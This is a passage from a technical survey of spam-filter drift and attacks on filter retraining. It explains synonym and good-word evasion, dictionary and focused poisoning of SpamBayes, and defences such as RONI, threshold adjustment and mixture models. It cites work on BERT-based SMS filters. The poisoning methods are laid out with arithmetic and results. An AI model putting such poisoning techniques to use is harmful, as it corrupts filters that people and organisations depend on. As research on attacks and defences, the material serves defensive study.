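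On average, the program tried to replace 36 words per message at the 60% setting and found no synonym for 23% of them. That is close to the number of changes that defeated all eight filters in the security evaluation, although there the spammer picked the words with the largest weights. Spreading the weight more evenly should offer some protection against synonyms, because the spammer has to replace more words. Globerson and Roweis (2006) considered this approach too generic and designed classifiers specifically to withstand the removal of the features whose loss would do the most damage, illustrating the method on spam filtering.

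Synonyms can also spoil an advertisement. The program changed "weight loss results" to "weight passing results" and sometimes replaced "go" with "locomote". Brand names such as "Viagra" have no synonyms, and changing letters added only three messages to DSPAM's total. Karlberger and colleagues suggested having a person pick the versions that read well.

The attack works only if the spammer's own filter gives words roughly the same weights as the recipients' filters. Karlberger and colleagues thought this likely because many people receive the same spam and its vocabulary changes slowly. In three archives from 2006, about 80 of the 100 most frequent words in one month's spam were also among the top 100 in another month. If spammers always used the same substitutes, filters would learn to treat those as spam words too. Choosing synonyms at random gave an average of 992 versions of each message,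 which could slow that learning.

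## How filters age, and what retraining recovers

Spam also changes when nobody is trying to get past a filter, because spammers start advertising new products and drop old ones. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2003), argued that researchers should study spam as a changing stream instead of a fixed collection. He counted the words in each week of an archive of spam that Paul Wouters received in 2002 and looked for bursts, which were weeks when a word occurred more than four times and its frequency differed significantly from its weekly average.

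"Click" and "free" came and went all year. "Nigeria", "Lagos" and "beneficiary" surged in week 18, during a wave of messages asking for help in moving money out of a Nigerian bank account, and "Christmas" surged late in the year. In April 2003, spammers advertised playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted". The campaign soon died down, and few of its distinctive words remained useful to a filter.

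Fawcett treated deliberate evasion as a separate cause of drift. His examples included spellings such as "v.ia.g.ra" and common English words that spammers added to distort word statistics. This padding offsets the evidence a filter has, whereas a new topic leaves the filter with less evidence than usual.

The proportion of spam drifts too. Fawcett combined Wouters's spam with his own legitimate mail from the same year and found that the weekly share of spam ranged from about 67% to 99%. The first term in the naive Bayes formula would vary between 0.71 and 4.60, a difference larger than the weight of "pills" in the earlier example. These figures are only an illustration because they mix two people's mail. Fawcett suggested tracking the share of spam with an average weighted toward recent weeks.

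### Training mail up to ten months old

In *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009) measured how much accuracy a filter loses as spam drifts, which Fawcett had not done. They noted that researchers had proposed many remedies for drift but had rarely measured the damage. They used the mail of two people. One lived in an English-speaking country and received 160,000 messages in about eight months, 95% of them spam. The other lived in a French-speaking country and received about 207,000 messages in eleven months.

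Martins da Cruz and Cormack always tested their filter on the most recent month of mail. They trained it on the month before, then repeated the test with progressively older months of training mail. Because the test messages stayed the same, a month with unusually easy spam could not distort the comparison. The filter was a form of logistic regression that used sequences of four characters instead of words and read only the first 3,500 characters of each message.

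The experiment followed the methods of TREC's spam track, which tested filters on messages in the order they arrived. In a chronological test like this, the filter scores each message after learning only from earlier mail. A random split, such as the cross-validation that Dalvi and colleagues used, can train the filter on half of a spam campaign and test it on the other half. Cormack and Bratko had already found that chronological tests are more accurate than tests that ignore the order.

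The table shows the ranking error, which is 100% minus the AUC. Good filters of the time stayed below 0.1%.

| Mailbox | Part of message used | Error with recent training mail | Error with old training mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking country | Whole message | 0.02% | 0.2% after six months, 0.1% after seven |
| English-speaking country | Body only | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| French-speaking country | Whole message | 0.015% | 0.025% |
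| French-speaking country | Body only | 0.02% | 0.1% |

Filters that read whole messages aged slowly. In the second mailbox, the rise from 0.015% to 0.025% over ten months may be due to chance, since the confidence interval ran from 0.005% to 0.05% throughout. The filter aged faster when it read only the body, where spammers put their padding. Martins da Cruz and Cormack suggested that headers change less than the text because spammers keep rewriting their messages to get past content filters but still send them through the same kind of network of hijacked computers.

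This experiment cannot separate new topics from evasion, because both change the message body. However, the spam came from archives, so its senders were not reacting to this filter. When Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer reacted to the Hotmail filters, the filters immediately let through most of the spam they had been blocking. That loss is not directly comparable with a ranking error, but ten months of ordinary change did far less damage than one targeted attack.

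### A filter that learned the date

Martins da Cruz and Cormack also tried training the filter on recent spam and old ham. In the first mailbox, this worked much worse than training on old mail of both kinds, even though the spam was more up to date. The filter caught practically all spam but blocked more and more legitimate mail. All the recent messages in its training data were spam, so it had learned to classify recent messages as spam.

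Removing the dates from the headers made no measurable difference. To find other clues to a message's age, Martins da Cruz and Cormack trained the same filter to tell the newest month's mail from the oldest and looked at the features it used. These included the time-zone offset during daylight saving time, the names and software versions of mail servers, and message identifiers computed from the clock. After they removed these clues, a filter trained on old spam and recent ham worked nearly as well as one trained on recent mail of both kinds.

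The remedy was less successful in the second mailbox, where training on old spam and recent legitimate mail did worse for much of the period than training on old mail of both kinds. Martins da Cruz and Cormack suspected that some clues remained in the text, such as mentions of the 2008 American presidential election in spam. Changes in legitimate mail also caused errors. In one test, 26 of the 60 legitimate messages the filter misclassified were news organisations' newsletters, which were unlike the rest of the recipient's mail.

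This matters to operators who collect fresh spam from trap addresses but reuse old legitimate messages, which are harder to obtain. It also makes some long-term studies of filters hard to interpret.

### Text-message filters over a decade

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied SMS spam over a longer period in *SpamDam*. They collected 76,577 spam texts that people had complained about on Twitter and its Chinese counterpart Weibo from 2018 to 2023, and added two public collections of spam and legitimate texts from 2012 and 2015. They trained four copies of BERT, a neural language model, one each on messages up to the end of 2012, 2015, 2018 and 2021. The table shows the share of spam that each model caught in the 2012 collection and in the first quarter of later years.

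| Training mail up to | 2012 collection | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 99.0% | 77.7% | 60.3% | 82.6% | 71.0% | 78.1% |
| 2015 | 97.9% | 68.4% | 52.3% | 73.5% | 66.2% | 70.3% |
| 2018 | 98.1% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.3% |
| 2021 | 97.1% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 100% |

These results don't look much like ageing, though Li and colleagues took them as proof that models age and need constant retraining. The 2012 model did better on spam from 2023 than on spam from 2020, and the 2015 model did worse than the 2012 model in every later quarter shown. The 2018 model lost less than one percentage point in four years. (Li and colleagues' text also gives a lower starting figure for the 2012 model, 94.85%.)

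The source of the messages is a more likely explanation. The 2012 collection is in English, while the later spam comes from complaints on social media and is in many languages. Nearly all of the Weibo messages are in Chinese. A model trained only on English texts would have had trouble with messages in other languages in any year.

The excellent results of the two newer models are also doubtful. All the legitimate messages in the training data came from the 2012 and 2015 collections, so these models learned from recent spam and old legitimate mail. The same combination had led Martins da Cruz and Cormack's filter to recognise recent messages. The table counts only spam, so a model that blocked every recent message would score 100%.

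Another test by Li and colleagues supports this suspicion. They trained a model on all four collections and tested it on a balanced set that used ordinary tweets in place of recent legitimate texts. The model misclassified 70.8% of the legitimate messages as spam, compared with 0.7% for a model that had also trained on tweets. Tweets differ from text messages, so the 70.8% figure may exaggerate the problem, but filters clearly need recent legitimate messages as much as they need recent spam.

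### How much new mail outweighs the old

If a filter learns from labelled mail by adding it to its old counts, its speed depends on how much old mail it keeps. Suppose that "agenda" occurs in 1% of N training spam messages and in 10% of ham, so that its weight is −2.30. Spammers then put the word in every message. After users have labelled k of the new messages, the word's frequency in spam is

(0.01N + k) / (N + k)

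The weight reaches zero when this frequency is also 10%, which gives k = 0.1N. A personal filter with 1,000 old spam messages needs 100 new ones. The Hotmail filters would have had about 250,000 old spam messages if half of their training mail was spam, so they would have needed about 25,000 new ones.

The filter starts to block some padded messages well before that point. An advertisement with "pills", "agenda" and "minutes" scores above zero once each good word's weight rises above −1.84, even if the weight of "pills" stays at 3.69.

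| Old spam messages kept | New ones needed to bring "agenda" to zero | New ones needed to block "pills, agenda, minutes" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 60 |
| 250,000 | 25,000 | 1,477 |

Spammers can respond to the partial correction by adding a few more words, which raises the number of labelled messages the filter needs.

Spammers can also rotate the words they add. If only one new spam message in five contains "agenda", the filter needs 0.9N new messages to neutralise the word, nine times as many as before. If no more than one in ten contains it, the weight never reaches zero, however many messages users label, because the word is at least as common in ham as in spam.

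### Forgetting old mail

One way to speed up learning is to use a window, which means training only on the most recent mail. With a window of 1,000 spam messages, 91 new ones bring "agenda" to zero, whether the filter has been running for a month or for ten years. (The number is slightly below 100 because each new message pushes out an old one.)

Another way is to keep all the mail but give it less weight as it ages. If each new spam message reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 0.1%, 96 new messages are enough. Lowd and Meek's extra copies of padded messages had a similar effect.

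Some filters adjust their weights after each labelled message and then discard it. Goodman and Yih did this with logistic regression, using gradient descent. For a message in which the filter estimates the probability of spam as p, the weight of each word changes by

η(y − p)xᵢ

Here y is 1 for spam and 0 for ham, xᵢ is 1 if the word is present, and η sets the size of the step. The advertisement with "pills", "agenda" and "minutes" scores −0.92, a spam probability of 0.29. If η is 0.1, labelling it as spam raises each word's weight by 0.07. After five such messages the score is above zero, no matter how many messages the filter learned from in earlier years. Legitimate messages containing "agenda" pull its weight back down, but only slightly if the filter already rates them as safe.

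Bogofilter, the free filter that VHA used for its hospitals, instead deletes words that have not appeared for some time, according to Martins da Cruz and Cormack. This removes the names of last year's products but not "agenda", which people use every week.

Discarding old mail also has drawbacks, especially for rare words. A good word that occurs in one legitimate message in 1,000 would be missing from 37% of windows holding 1,000 legitimate messages. In a collection of 250,000, it would occur about 250 times, often enough for a reliable weight. A filter trained on a short window also loses the vocabulary of Christmas spam every year. Spammers could exploit this by dropping a good word such as "agenda" until the window no longer contained their old messages and then using it again, much as the simulated spammer did in Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game.

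Fast learning also increases the harm done by each wrong label and by each message sent to manipulate the training. Martins da Cruz and Cormack cite work by Sculley on filters that train on the same mail repeatedly until they make no mistakes on it. A few wrong labels can easily ruin such a filter.

For the second mailbox, Martins da Cruz and Cormack compared an unchanged filter with filters that kept their original training mail and added all later spam, all later legitimate mail, or both. Adding both gave the lowest error overall. Adding only one kind was better than adding nothing, and new spam helped more than new legitimate mail. But a filter updated with only one kind made more mistakes on the other, so one that learned only from new spam blocked more legitimate mail. Retraining had little room to help, since the unchanged filter's error had risen only to about 0.025%. The experiment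 used one type of filter, and Martins da Cruz and Cormack thought naive Bayes might behave differently.

### Choosing which messages and words to keep

A window discards messages by date alone, even if they are still useful. Delany and colleagues (2005), in *A Case-based Technique for Tracking Concept Drift in Spam Filtering*, instead used a filter that compares each message with stored examples, or cases, and judges it by the most similar ones, so there are no word weights to recompute. When someone corrects a mistake, the filter can store that message as a new case. A padded advertisement that got through once is then evidence against the next one from the same campaign, which will closely resemble it, even if thousands of older messages contain the same good words.

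A filter that compares messages by a fixed list of words needs new words as well as new cases. If the list dates from before the Nigerian scam and lacks "Lagos" and "beneficiary", the filter cannot use those words to match messages, however many examples users supply. Delany and colleagues therefore also reselected the features from time to time so that the filter could use new words. They found that both kinds of update helped the filter keep up with drift.

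The same applies to filters that add up weights. Jorgensen and colleagues' filters, for example, used 500 words each. Retraining such a filter without choosing the words again would correct the weights of those 500 and ignore every other word in new spam. Choosing the words again may also replace a good word with a more useful one once an attack has made it equally common in spam and ham, because it then no longer helps to separate them.

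Another way to keep what was learned from older mail is to use an ensemble, a group of classifiers that vote on each message. A new member can be trained on each batch of mail while the older ones stay in place. Wang and colleagues weighted each member's vote by its accuracy, and Kolter and Maloof also added and removed members as performance changed. A classifier trained in December could then lose influence by June and regain it at Christmas. But setting the weights requires recent labelled mail, and a new spam campaign can evade all the older members at once.

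In *A Comparison of Ensemble and Case-Base Maintenance Techniques for Handling Concept Drift*, Delany, Cunningham and Tsymbal (2006) found that updating a single case-based spam filter worked better than the ensembles they tried. This makes sense if spam campaigns are short and specific, because a case-based filter can use a new example in its next decision, while an ensemble needs a large enough batch of examples to train a new member.

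### Retraining without new labels

All these methods need people to label new mail. Chinavle, Kolari and colleagues (2009), in *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam*, tried to detect spam blogs without people labeling new examples. Such blogs typically combine text copied from legitimate websites with advertisements or links, which resembles a good word attack that uses whole passages instead of single words.

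Their five classifiers each used a different part of a blog: its words, short character sequences, outgoing links, the text of links, or HTML tags. Copying better text into a spam blog changes its words but may leave its links unchanged. If so, the word and link classifiers start to disagree, and a program can measure this disagreement without knowing which classifier is right. The word and tag classifiers agreed on 76% of blogs from 2005 but, without retraining, on only 69.5% of blogs from 2006.

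Chinavle and colleagues trained the classifiers on 1,400 blogs from 2005 and applied them to 1,500 from 2006. After every 100 blogs, they checked how often each pair of classifiers agreed. If a pair's agreement fell below 95% of its original level, they retrained either both classifiers or only the one involved in the most such pairs. For retraining, they used either the classifiers' majority vote or the correct labels. The table gives the ensemble's accuracy and the average number of times they retrained a classifier.

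| Classifiers retrained | Accuracy, ensemble's own labels | Retrainings | Accuracy, correct labels | Retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0 | 93% | 0 |
| Only the weakest | 94.9% | 6.8 | 95.1% | 7 |
| All those in weak pairs | 95.0% | 17.6 | 95.9% | 14.8 |
| All five every time | 95.1% | 65 | 96.4% | 65 |

Retraining on the ensemble's own verdicts gave more than half the benefit of constant retraining with correct labels. Retraining only the weakest classifier did nearly as well as retraining all the classifiers, with about a tenth of the work.

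Chinavle and colleagues shuffled the 2006 blogs, which made the test easier because the ensemble faced a single jump from 2005 to 2006 instead of continuing drift. The two years' samples also came from different places, and the 2005 spam blogs had already got past a search engine's filter, so part of the change in agreement may reflect the sampling. The main weakness is that the method relies on most of the classifiers being right. Chinavle and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers can all agree on a wrong label. If copied text fooled three of the five, the ensemble would label those spam blogs as legitimate and train the other two to make the same mistake.

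*EvoMail* (2025) describes a filter that generates some of its own training examples. One component rewrites spam to get past the current detector, for instance by disguising characters or composing new phishing text. The detector then trains on the versions it missed. It also keeps compressed records of these failures in a memory of limited size and deletes the oldest ones. The detector considers senders, web addresses and attachments as well as the text, and uses a language model to judge how they are related.

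The developers tested EvoMail on simulated drift in three phases. The first contained spam with typical keywords and templates, the second added disguised characters and changing web domains, and the third contained AI-written phishing mail with forged headers and attachments. They trained the models on the first phase and updated them on the later ones. EvoMail's AUC fell from 0.964 to 0.917. The AUC of a BERT model that read only the text fell from 0.951 to 0.881, and that of a simpler model that combined text with other information about each message fell from 0.957 to 0.896.

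These are the developers' own figures, and the advantage is modest. The developers also produced both the simulated drift and the attacks used in training, so if the two were similar, the filter had been trained on examples like those in its test. Removing the memory lowered the filter's F1 score from 89.6% to 84.8%. F1 combines the share of spam caught with the share of blocked mail that was spam. But that test did not involve drift, so it is unknown how much the memory contributed to the smaller decline under drift. Even with updates, every model lost accuracy from one phase to the next.

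### Labels, delays and legitimate mail

The calculation for "agenda" counts labelled messages, but a spammer cares about time. If users label 500 new spam messages a day, a filter with 250,000 old spam messages needs 50 days to neutralise the word, and a filter with a window of 1,000 needs less than five hours. Any delay between delivery and labelling adds to these times. Users may not label Friday evening's mail until Monday, and a spammer can finish a campaign over the weekend.

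Retraining takes less work if the operator asks users for fewer labels. Many free filters train only on their mistakes, which works well against padding because the messages that users report are the ones that got through. Other filters ask users to label messages that score near the threshold. But a padded message may score far below the threshold, so the filter would never ask about it, and if the user simply deletes it, the filter gets no label to learn from.

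Retraining also encourages spammers to change their methods. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering*, a review by Bhowmick and Hazarika (2016), reports that retraining was effective enough to make spammers abandon one way of disguising words for another. A filter can therefore need newly labeled mail indefinitely, even if retraining defeats each trick in turn.

Retraining on padded spam can also send legitimate mail to the spam folder. Suppose a colleague's message contains "agenda" and "offer", and "offer" has a weight of +1.50. The filter originally scores the message at −0.80 and delivers it. After retraining reduces the weight of "agenda" to zero, the same message scores +1.50 and goes to the spam folder. Bhowmick and Hazarika also describe a higher rate of false positives as a side effect of training on padded spam.

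How much this matters depends on how many good words the spammers use. Lowd and Meek's retrained filters remained effective against padding from lists of 1,000 words because the filters' many other features still provided plenty of evidence that a message was ham. If spammers used every good word, retraining would eventually produce a filter much like Fleshman and colleagues', which had no negative weights and blocked far more legitimate mail than the ordinary version.

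A filter may be slow to regain its lost protection after spammers stop padding their messages. In the earlier example, it took 25,000 padded messages to raise the weight of "agenda" to zero. If that filter keeps all its old mail and the word again appears in only 1% of new spam, it needs another 2.2 million spam messages to bring the weight down to −1.61, still short of the original −2.30. A filter trained on only the latest 1,000 spam messages would be back at −2.30 after 1,000 new ones.

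## Attacks on the retraining itself

Retraining also gives spammers a way to influence a filter. In the earlier examples, pill sellers turned "agenda" into a spam word without meaning to. An attacker can do the same deliberately to make the filter block legitimate mail.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested this on SpamBayes in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). They considered two kinds of attacker. A spammer may want the filter to block so much legitimate mail that people switch it off, or search their spam folders and see the advertisements there. A company bidding for a contract may want to keep a competitor's bid from reaching the customer.

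The study assumed that an organisation trains one filter on everyone's mail and retrains it regularly, such as weekly. The attacker can write anything in the body of a message but has little control over the headers, and the recipients label all the attack messages as spam. Those labels are correct, since the messages are unsolicited, so checking them would not expose the attack. *SAGE* (2026) makes the same point about poisoning with correctly labelled examples in general. It also cites a finding that attackers could have controlled 0.01% of some very large web data sets by buying expired domains; a spammer only has to send mail to get into a filter's training data.

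### How SpamBayes reaches a verdict

For each word w, SpamBayes compares the share of spam that contains it with the share of ham that contains it. With N_S spam and N_H ham messages in training, of which N_S(w) and N_H(w) contain the word, the raw score is

P(w) = (N_S(w)/N_S) / (N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H)

A word that occurs only in ham gets 0, and one that occurs only in spam gets 1. Such scores are unreliable for rare words, so SpamBayes pulls them towards 0.5. With the default settings given by Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, a dissertation that extends the 2008 study, the smoothed score is

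f(w) = (0.5 + N(w)·P(w)) / (1 + N(w))

where N(w) is the number of training messages containing the word. A word that has occurred once, in spam, scores 0.75.

To classify a message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the scores of these n words as follows:

S = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln f(w))

H = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln(1 − f(w)))

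I = (1 + S − H) / 2

F is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. S approaches 1 when the scores are high, and H approaches 1 when they are low, so I runs from 0 for clear ham to 1 for clear spam. By default, SpamBayes labels a message ham if I is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and unsure otherwise.

For example, a message with ten informative words that each score 0.09 gets an I of almost zero. If five of those scores rise to 0.95, I becomes 0.58 and the filter labels the message unsure. Nelson and colleagues considered this nearly as bad for legitimate mail as labeling it spam. Some mail programs move unsure messages to a separate folder, which the user has to search. Others leave them in the inbox, along with any unsure spam.

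### A dictionary labelled as spam

In SpamBayes, a word's score depends only on how often that word occurs in spam and legitimate mail. Adding one word to an attack message therefore doesn't weaken the effect of another, and raising a word's score hardly ever lowers the score of a message that contains it. For an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail, the best attack message would thus include every possible word. Nelson and colleagues approximated this in what they called the dictionary attack, using an English dictionary of 98,568 words from the spelling checker Aspell, and the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet posts.

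The attack works best on rare words. Suppose a filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and users then label 101 dictionary messages as spam. The table shows how the scores of three words change under the formulas above.

| Word | Ham messages containing it | Spam messages containing it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agenda | 500 | 50 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| tender | 50 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
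| theodolite | 5 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.95 |

"Agenda" is still a good word, because 101 messages are few compared with the 500 legitimate ones that contain it. About five dictionary messages are enough to make "theodolite" neutral, and more than that make it a spam word. But each rare word appears in few messages, so the attacker needs a long list to be sure of including some of the rare words in a given message.

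Nelson repeated the experiment with 10,000 training messages, half of them spam, from TREC's 2005 collection. The table shows how much legitimate mail SpamBayes classified as spam or unsure after training on 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training mail.

| Words in each attack message | Legitimate mail misclassified |
|---|---|
| Every possible word (simulated) | 96% |
| 90,000 most frequent Usenet words | 37% |
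| 25,000 most frequent Usenet words | 19% |
| Aspell dictionary | 18% |

The 25,000 Usenet words did as much damage as an Aspell list four times as long, because Usenet posts contain slang and common misspellings that people also use in email. Nelson considered the filter unusable at all these error rates. That seems fair, since a user who loses nearly one legitimate message in five has to check everything the filter sets aside.

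The 1% figure counts messages, however, and these messages are very long. When the attack made up 2% of the messages, the Aspell version contained seven times as many tokens as all the original mail. A filter could refuse to learn from very long messages, since fewer than 1% of the legitimate ones in the collection had more than 5,000 tokens. Nelson pointed out that the collection's editors had removed many attachments, so real mail may be longer, and that an attacker could split the dictionary among several messages. But at 5,000 words per message, one copy of the Aspell dictionary takes 20 messages, so 101 copies would take about 2,000, or a sixth of the training mail.

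### Blocking one expected message

An attacker who knows roughly what a particular message will say does not need the dictionary. In one example of this focused attack, a dishonest bidder sends the customer spam containing the names of a competitor, its products and its staff. Once the filter is retrained on that spam, those words count against the competitor's bid. The attack messages are about as long as ordinary mail, so a length limit would not stop them.

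Nelson and colleagues tried this with 20 legitimate messages as targets, using a filter trained on 5,000 messages and 300 attack messages. (They describe 300 as 16% of the original training mail, but it is 6%.) When the attacker could guess only 30% of a target's words, the filter's classification still changed for 60% of the targets. They reported that a well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time.

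In Nelson's later version, the attacker knew a fixed share of the words, and each target had more than 100 tokens. With half the words known and 101 attack messages among 10,000, SpamBayes misclassified the target more than 90% of the time, though many of these verdicts may have been "unsure". In a separate test on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% attack mail, knowing half the words made 23% of targets spam and 71% unsure. Knowing 90% of the words made 79% spam. When the verdict is unsure, whether the customer misses the bid depends on where the mail program puts unsure messages.

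Words the attacker fails to guess become slightly better evidence of ham. Each attack message raises the total number of spam messages but not the counts for those words, so the fraction of spam containing them falls. This kept few target messages from being misclassified, because the scores of the guessed words rose much more than the scores of the others fell.

Nelson also tested an attack that gets spam delivered. The attacker sends harmless text, such as newspaper articles, with the same headers that their later spam will use. If users label these messages as ham, the filter learns to associate those headers with legitimate mail. When such messages made up 1% of the training mail, SpamBayes failed to recognise more than 80% of the attacker's later spam, compared with about 10% before. Nelson found this attack less plausible because it relies on users accepting the messages as legitimate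 or neglecting to correct the filter. But even labelling them as spam raised the share of ordinary spam that the filter missed to nearly 15%.

### Poisoning by padding

Even spammers who only want to get past a filter can poison it. In *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) added 100 common English words to the body and two more to the subject line of every spam message in Ling-Spam. Dalvi and colleagues also used this collection, which comes from a linguistics mailing list. The added words came from a published list of 1,000 for learners of English. Nearly all of those words occurred in the collection, where they made up 43% of the text.

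Stern and colleagues padded both the training spam and the test spam, whereas Wittel and Wu padded only the test message. Stern's group tested naive Bayes with all words and with the less informative words removed.

| Filter | Precision, no padding | Precision, padded spam | Spam caught, no padding | Spam caught, padded spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All words | 84.7% | 67.1% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Uninformative words removed | 94.5% | 84.5% | 99.6% | 100% |

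The padding made spam easier to catch, because the filter had learned that the added words were typical of spam, but it also caused more legitimate mail to be blocked. Judging from the precision figures, the filter using all words blocked about 235 of the 2,412 legitimate messages instead of about 87. This is an extreme case, since every spam message in the training data contained the padding.

Stern and colleagues doubted that spammers could achieve this in practice, because the biggest senders would all have to take part. They compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. If most spammers pad their mail with common words, those words become suspect, and a spammer who leaves them out has a better chance of getting through.

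Graham-Cumming poisoned a filter to make it more lenient rather than stricter. He relied on the side effect seen in the focused attack, in which training on spam that lacks a word makes that word less indicative of spam. Each message he sent had the headers of a real spam message, so that the filter would classify it as spam, and a body consisting of one random eight-letter string, such as "HLAHEJGE". The filter retrained on every message, using its own classification as the label.

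The test mail contained 3,417 ordinary spam messages, of which the filter originally missed about seven. After 341,700 one-word messages, it missed 101. The attack therefore required roughly 3,600 extra messages for each additional advertisement delivered, and Graham-Cumming called it impractical. The attack also corrected one of the filter's mistakes on legitimate mail.

The effect was smaller than expected from the arithmetic. With 100 one-word messages for each real spam message, "pills" would fall from 20% of spam to about 0.2%, below its 0.5% in ham, and its weight would change from +3.69 to −0.93. The effect may have been smaller because the one-word messages had spam headers, and the words in those headers remained common in spam. Graham-Cumming suggested deleting rare words from the database or not training on every message. Training only on mistakes would defeat this attack, since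 the filter classifies the one-word messages correctly. It would help less against the dictionary attack, because a message full of ordinary words may get through, and the filter will then train on it when users report it.

### Testing a message before learning from it

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. Before the filter learns from a message, a program trains two small filters, one with the message and one without it, and compares their mistakes on mail with known labels. If the message causes too many extra mistakes, the program leaves it out of the training data.

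In the first test, the small filters learned from 20 messages and classified 50. On average, adding a dictionary message made them misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate messages, while adding an ordinary spam message made them misclassify at most 4.4 more. A cut-off between the two figures flagged every dictionary message and no ordinary spam.

Nelson then ran a larger test with small filters, each trained on 100 messages and tested on another 100. RONI rejected a message if its effect on accuracy was more than three standard deviations worse than the typical effect of ordinary mail. The table shows the results for inboxes of about 1,000 messages. In the inboxes that were attacked, 1% of the messages were attack mail. For the focused attacks, the figures cover only the target messages.

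| Attack | Legitimate mail classified as ham, no defence | Legitimate mail classified as ham, with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 95% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 95% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 95% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| Focused, half the words known | 5.8% | 19% |
| Focused, all words known | 0% | 21% |

RONI again caught every dictionary-attack message. It failed against the focused attack because a message designed to block one future bid causes few mistakes on last month's mail. Even when the attacker knew all the target's words, RONI rejected only a quarter of the attack messages.

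RONI also rejected about 3% of ordinary mail. The filter trained on the remaining messages recognised slightly less ham but 87% of spam instead of 80%, so some ordinary messages had apparently done more harm than good. RONI takes a lot of computation, because the program has to train and compare several filters for each new message. Nelson also warned that it could slow learning, because a new kind of spam may resemble legitimate mail more than it resembles earlier spam. This applies directly to spam padded with good words, which a filter most needs to learn from.

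On the SpamBayes mailing list, Justin Mason, who had worked with Stern on the 2004 study, suggested implementing RONI. Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that he thought he was already doing something similar intuitively when he trained his filter by hand.

### Moving the thresholds

The other defence that Nelson and colleagues tried leaves the attack messages in the training data and adjusts the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as ham. If both rise by about the same amount, spam still scores higher than ham, and new thresholds could separate them. The program trains a filter on half of the mail, scores the other half, and calculates for each possible threshold t

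g(t) = (spam scoring below t) / (spam scoring below t + ham scoring above t)

This is the proportion of spam among the messages on the wrong side of t. The program sets the lower threshold where g is 0.05 and the upper one where g is 0.95. For a narrower unsure range, it uses g values of 0.10 and 0.90 instead.

With this defence, SpamBayes never classified legitimate mail as spam, however strong the dictionary attack was, and marked only a moderate amount as unsure. But it also marked almost all spam as unsure, even when only 1% of the training mail came from the attacker. The attack had evidently raised the scores and mixed up their order. Users would no longer lose legitimate mail to the spam folder, but the filter would barely sort their mail.

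### A separate model for the attack

RONI needs mail that the attacker has not touched, both to train the small filters and to test them. An operator who discovers that the original training data may be poisoned has no such mail. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Miller, Hu and colleagues, 2018) describes a method designed for this case as well as for retraining.

They blamed the vulnerability on the way naive Bayes describes all spam with a single set of word frequencies, so that attack messages and advertisements are averaged together. Their filter can use two sets:

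P(x | spam) = β₁P₁(x) + β₂P₂(x)

P₁ is meant to describe real spam and P₂ the attack, and β₁ and β₂ are their shares of the messages labelled spam. The messages don't need to be labelled by group. If the original training data may be poisoned, the program starts P₁ with the word frequencies of everything labelled spam and P₂ with those of ham, because attack messages resemble ham. It then estimates how likely each message is to belong to each group, recalculates the word frequencies from those estimates, and repeats both steps until the results settle. It uses a statistical criterion to test whether the second group improves the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. Finally, it discards the group whose messages mostly look like ham.

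Miller and colleagues trained the filter on 8,000 ham and 7,977 spam messages and added up to 100,000 attack messages, whose words they drew at random according to their frequency in ham. When the attack arrived during retraining, the filter's accuracy stayed at about 90% at every attack strength, while ordinary naive Bayes deteriorated rapidly beyond 20,000 attack messages. When the attack was already in the original training data, the filter did about as well as naive Bayes against weak attacks and far better against strong ones.

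Naive Bayes withstood this attack much longer than SpamBayes withstood the dictionary attack. The attack messages were only as long as ordinary spam, so each contained a tiny fraction of the vocabulary. The experiment shows that Naive Bayes can withstand huge numbers of such messages, but it did not test a focused attack, which would add far fewer messages.

Miller and colleagues left the combination of poisoning and natural drift for future work. They suggested using a separate group for drifting spam and expected to identify the poisoning because it would look more like ham. Good word attacks make that doubtful, since padding an advertisement also makes it look like ham. The program might discard the padded advertisements as poison, and the filter would keep letting them through.

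General research on poisoning still draws on these ideas. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) lists RONI among existing defences, along with searching for outliers and using a small set of trusted data to guide training. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) cites the attack on SpamBayes to show that an attacker with limited access to training data can neutralise a filter.

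There is less evidence about what attackers do in practice. Nelson reprints messages that colleagues received between 2006 and 2010, which contained lists of words such as "brocade", "asphyxiate" and "bladderwort" but no advertisement. He took them as strong evidence of possible attacks, though he knew of none on the scale needed to poison a large mail service. The messages could also have been padded spam that was missing its advertisement. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, says the most common form of poisoning observed is polluting training data to shift a classifier's boundary, but that claim covers classifiers in general.

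### Learning quickly without learning from attackers

Suppose that a filter trains on the latest N spam messages, and that a word occurs in a share s of that spam and a larger share h of ham. If every new spam message contains the word, the number needed to bring its weight to zero is

N(h − s) / (1 − s)

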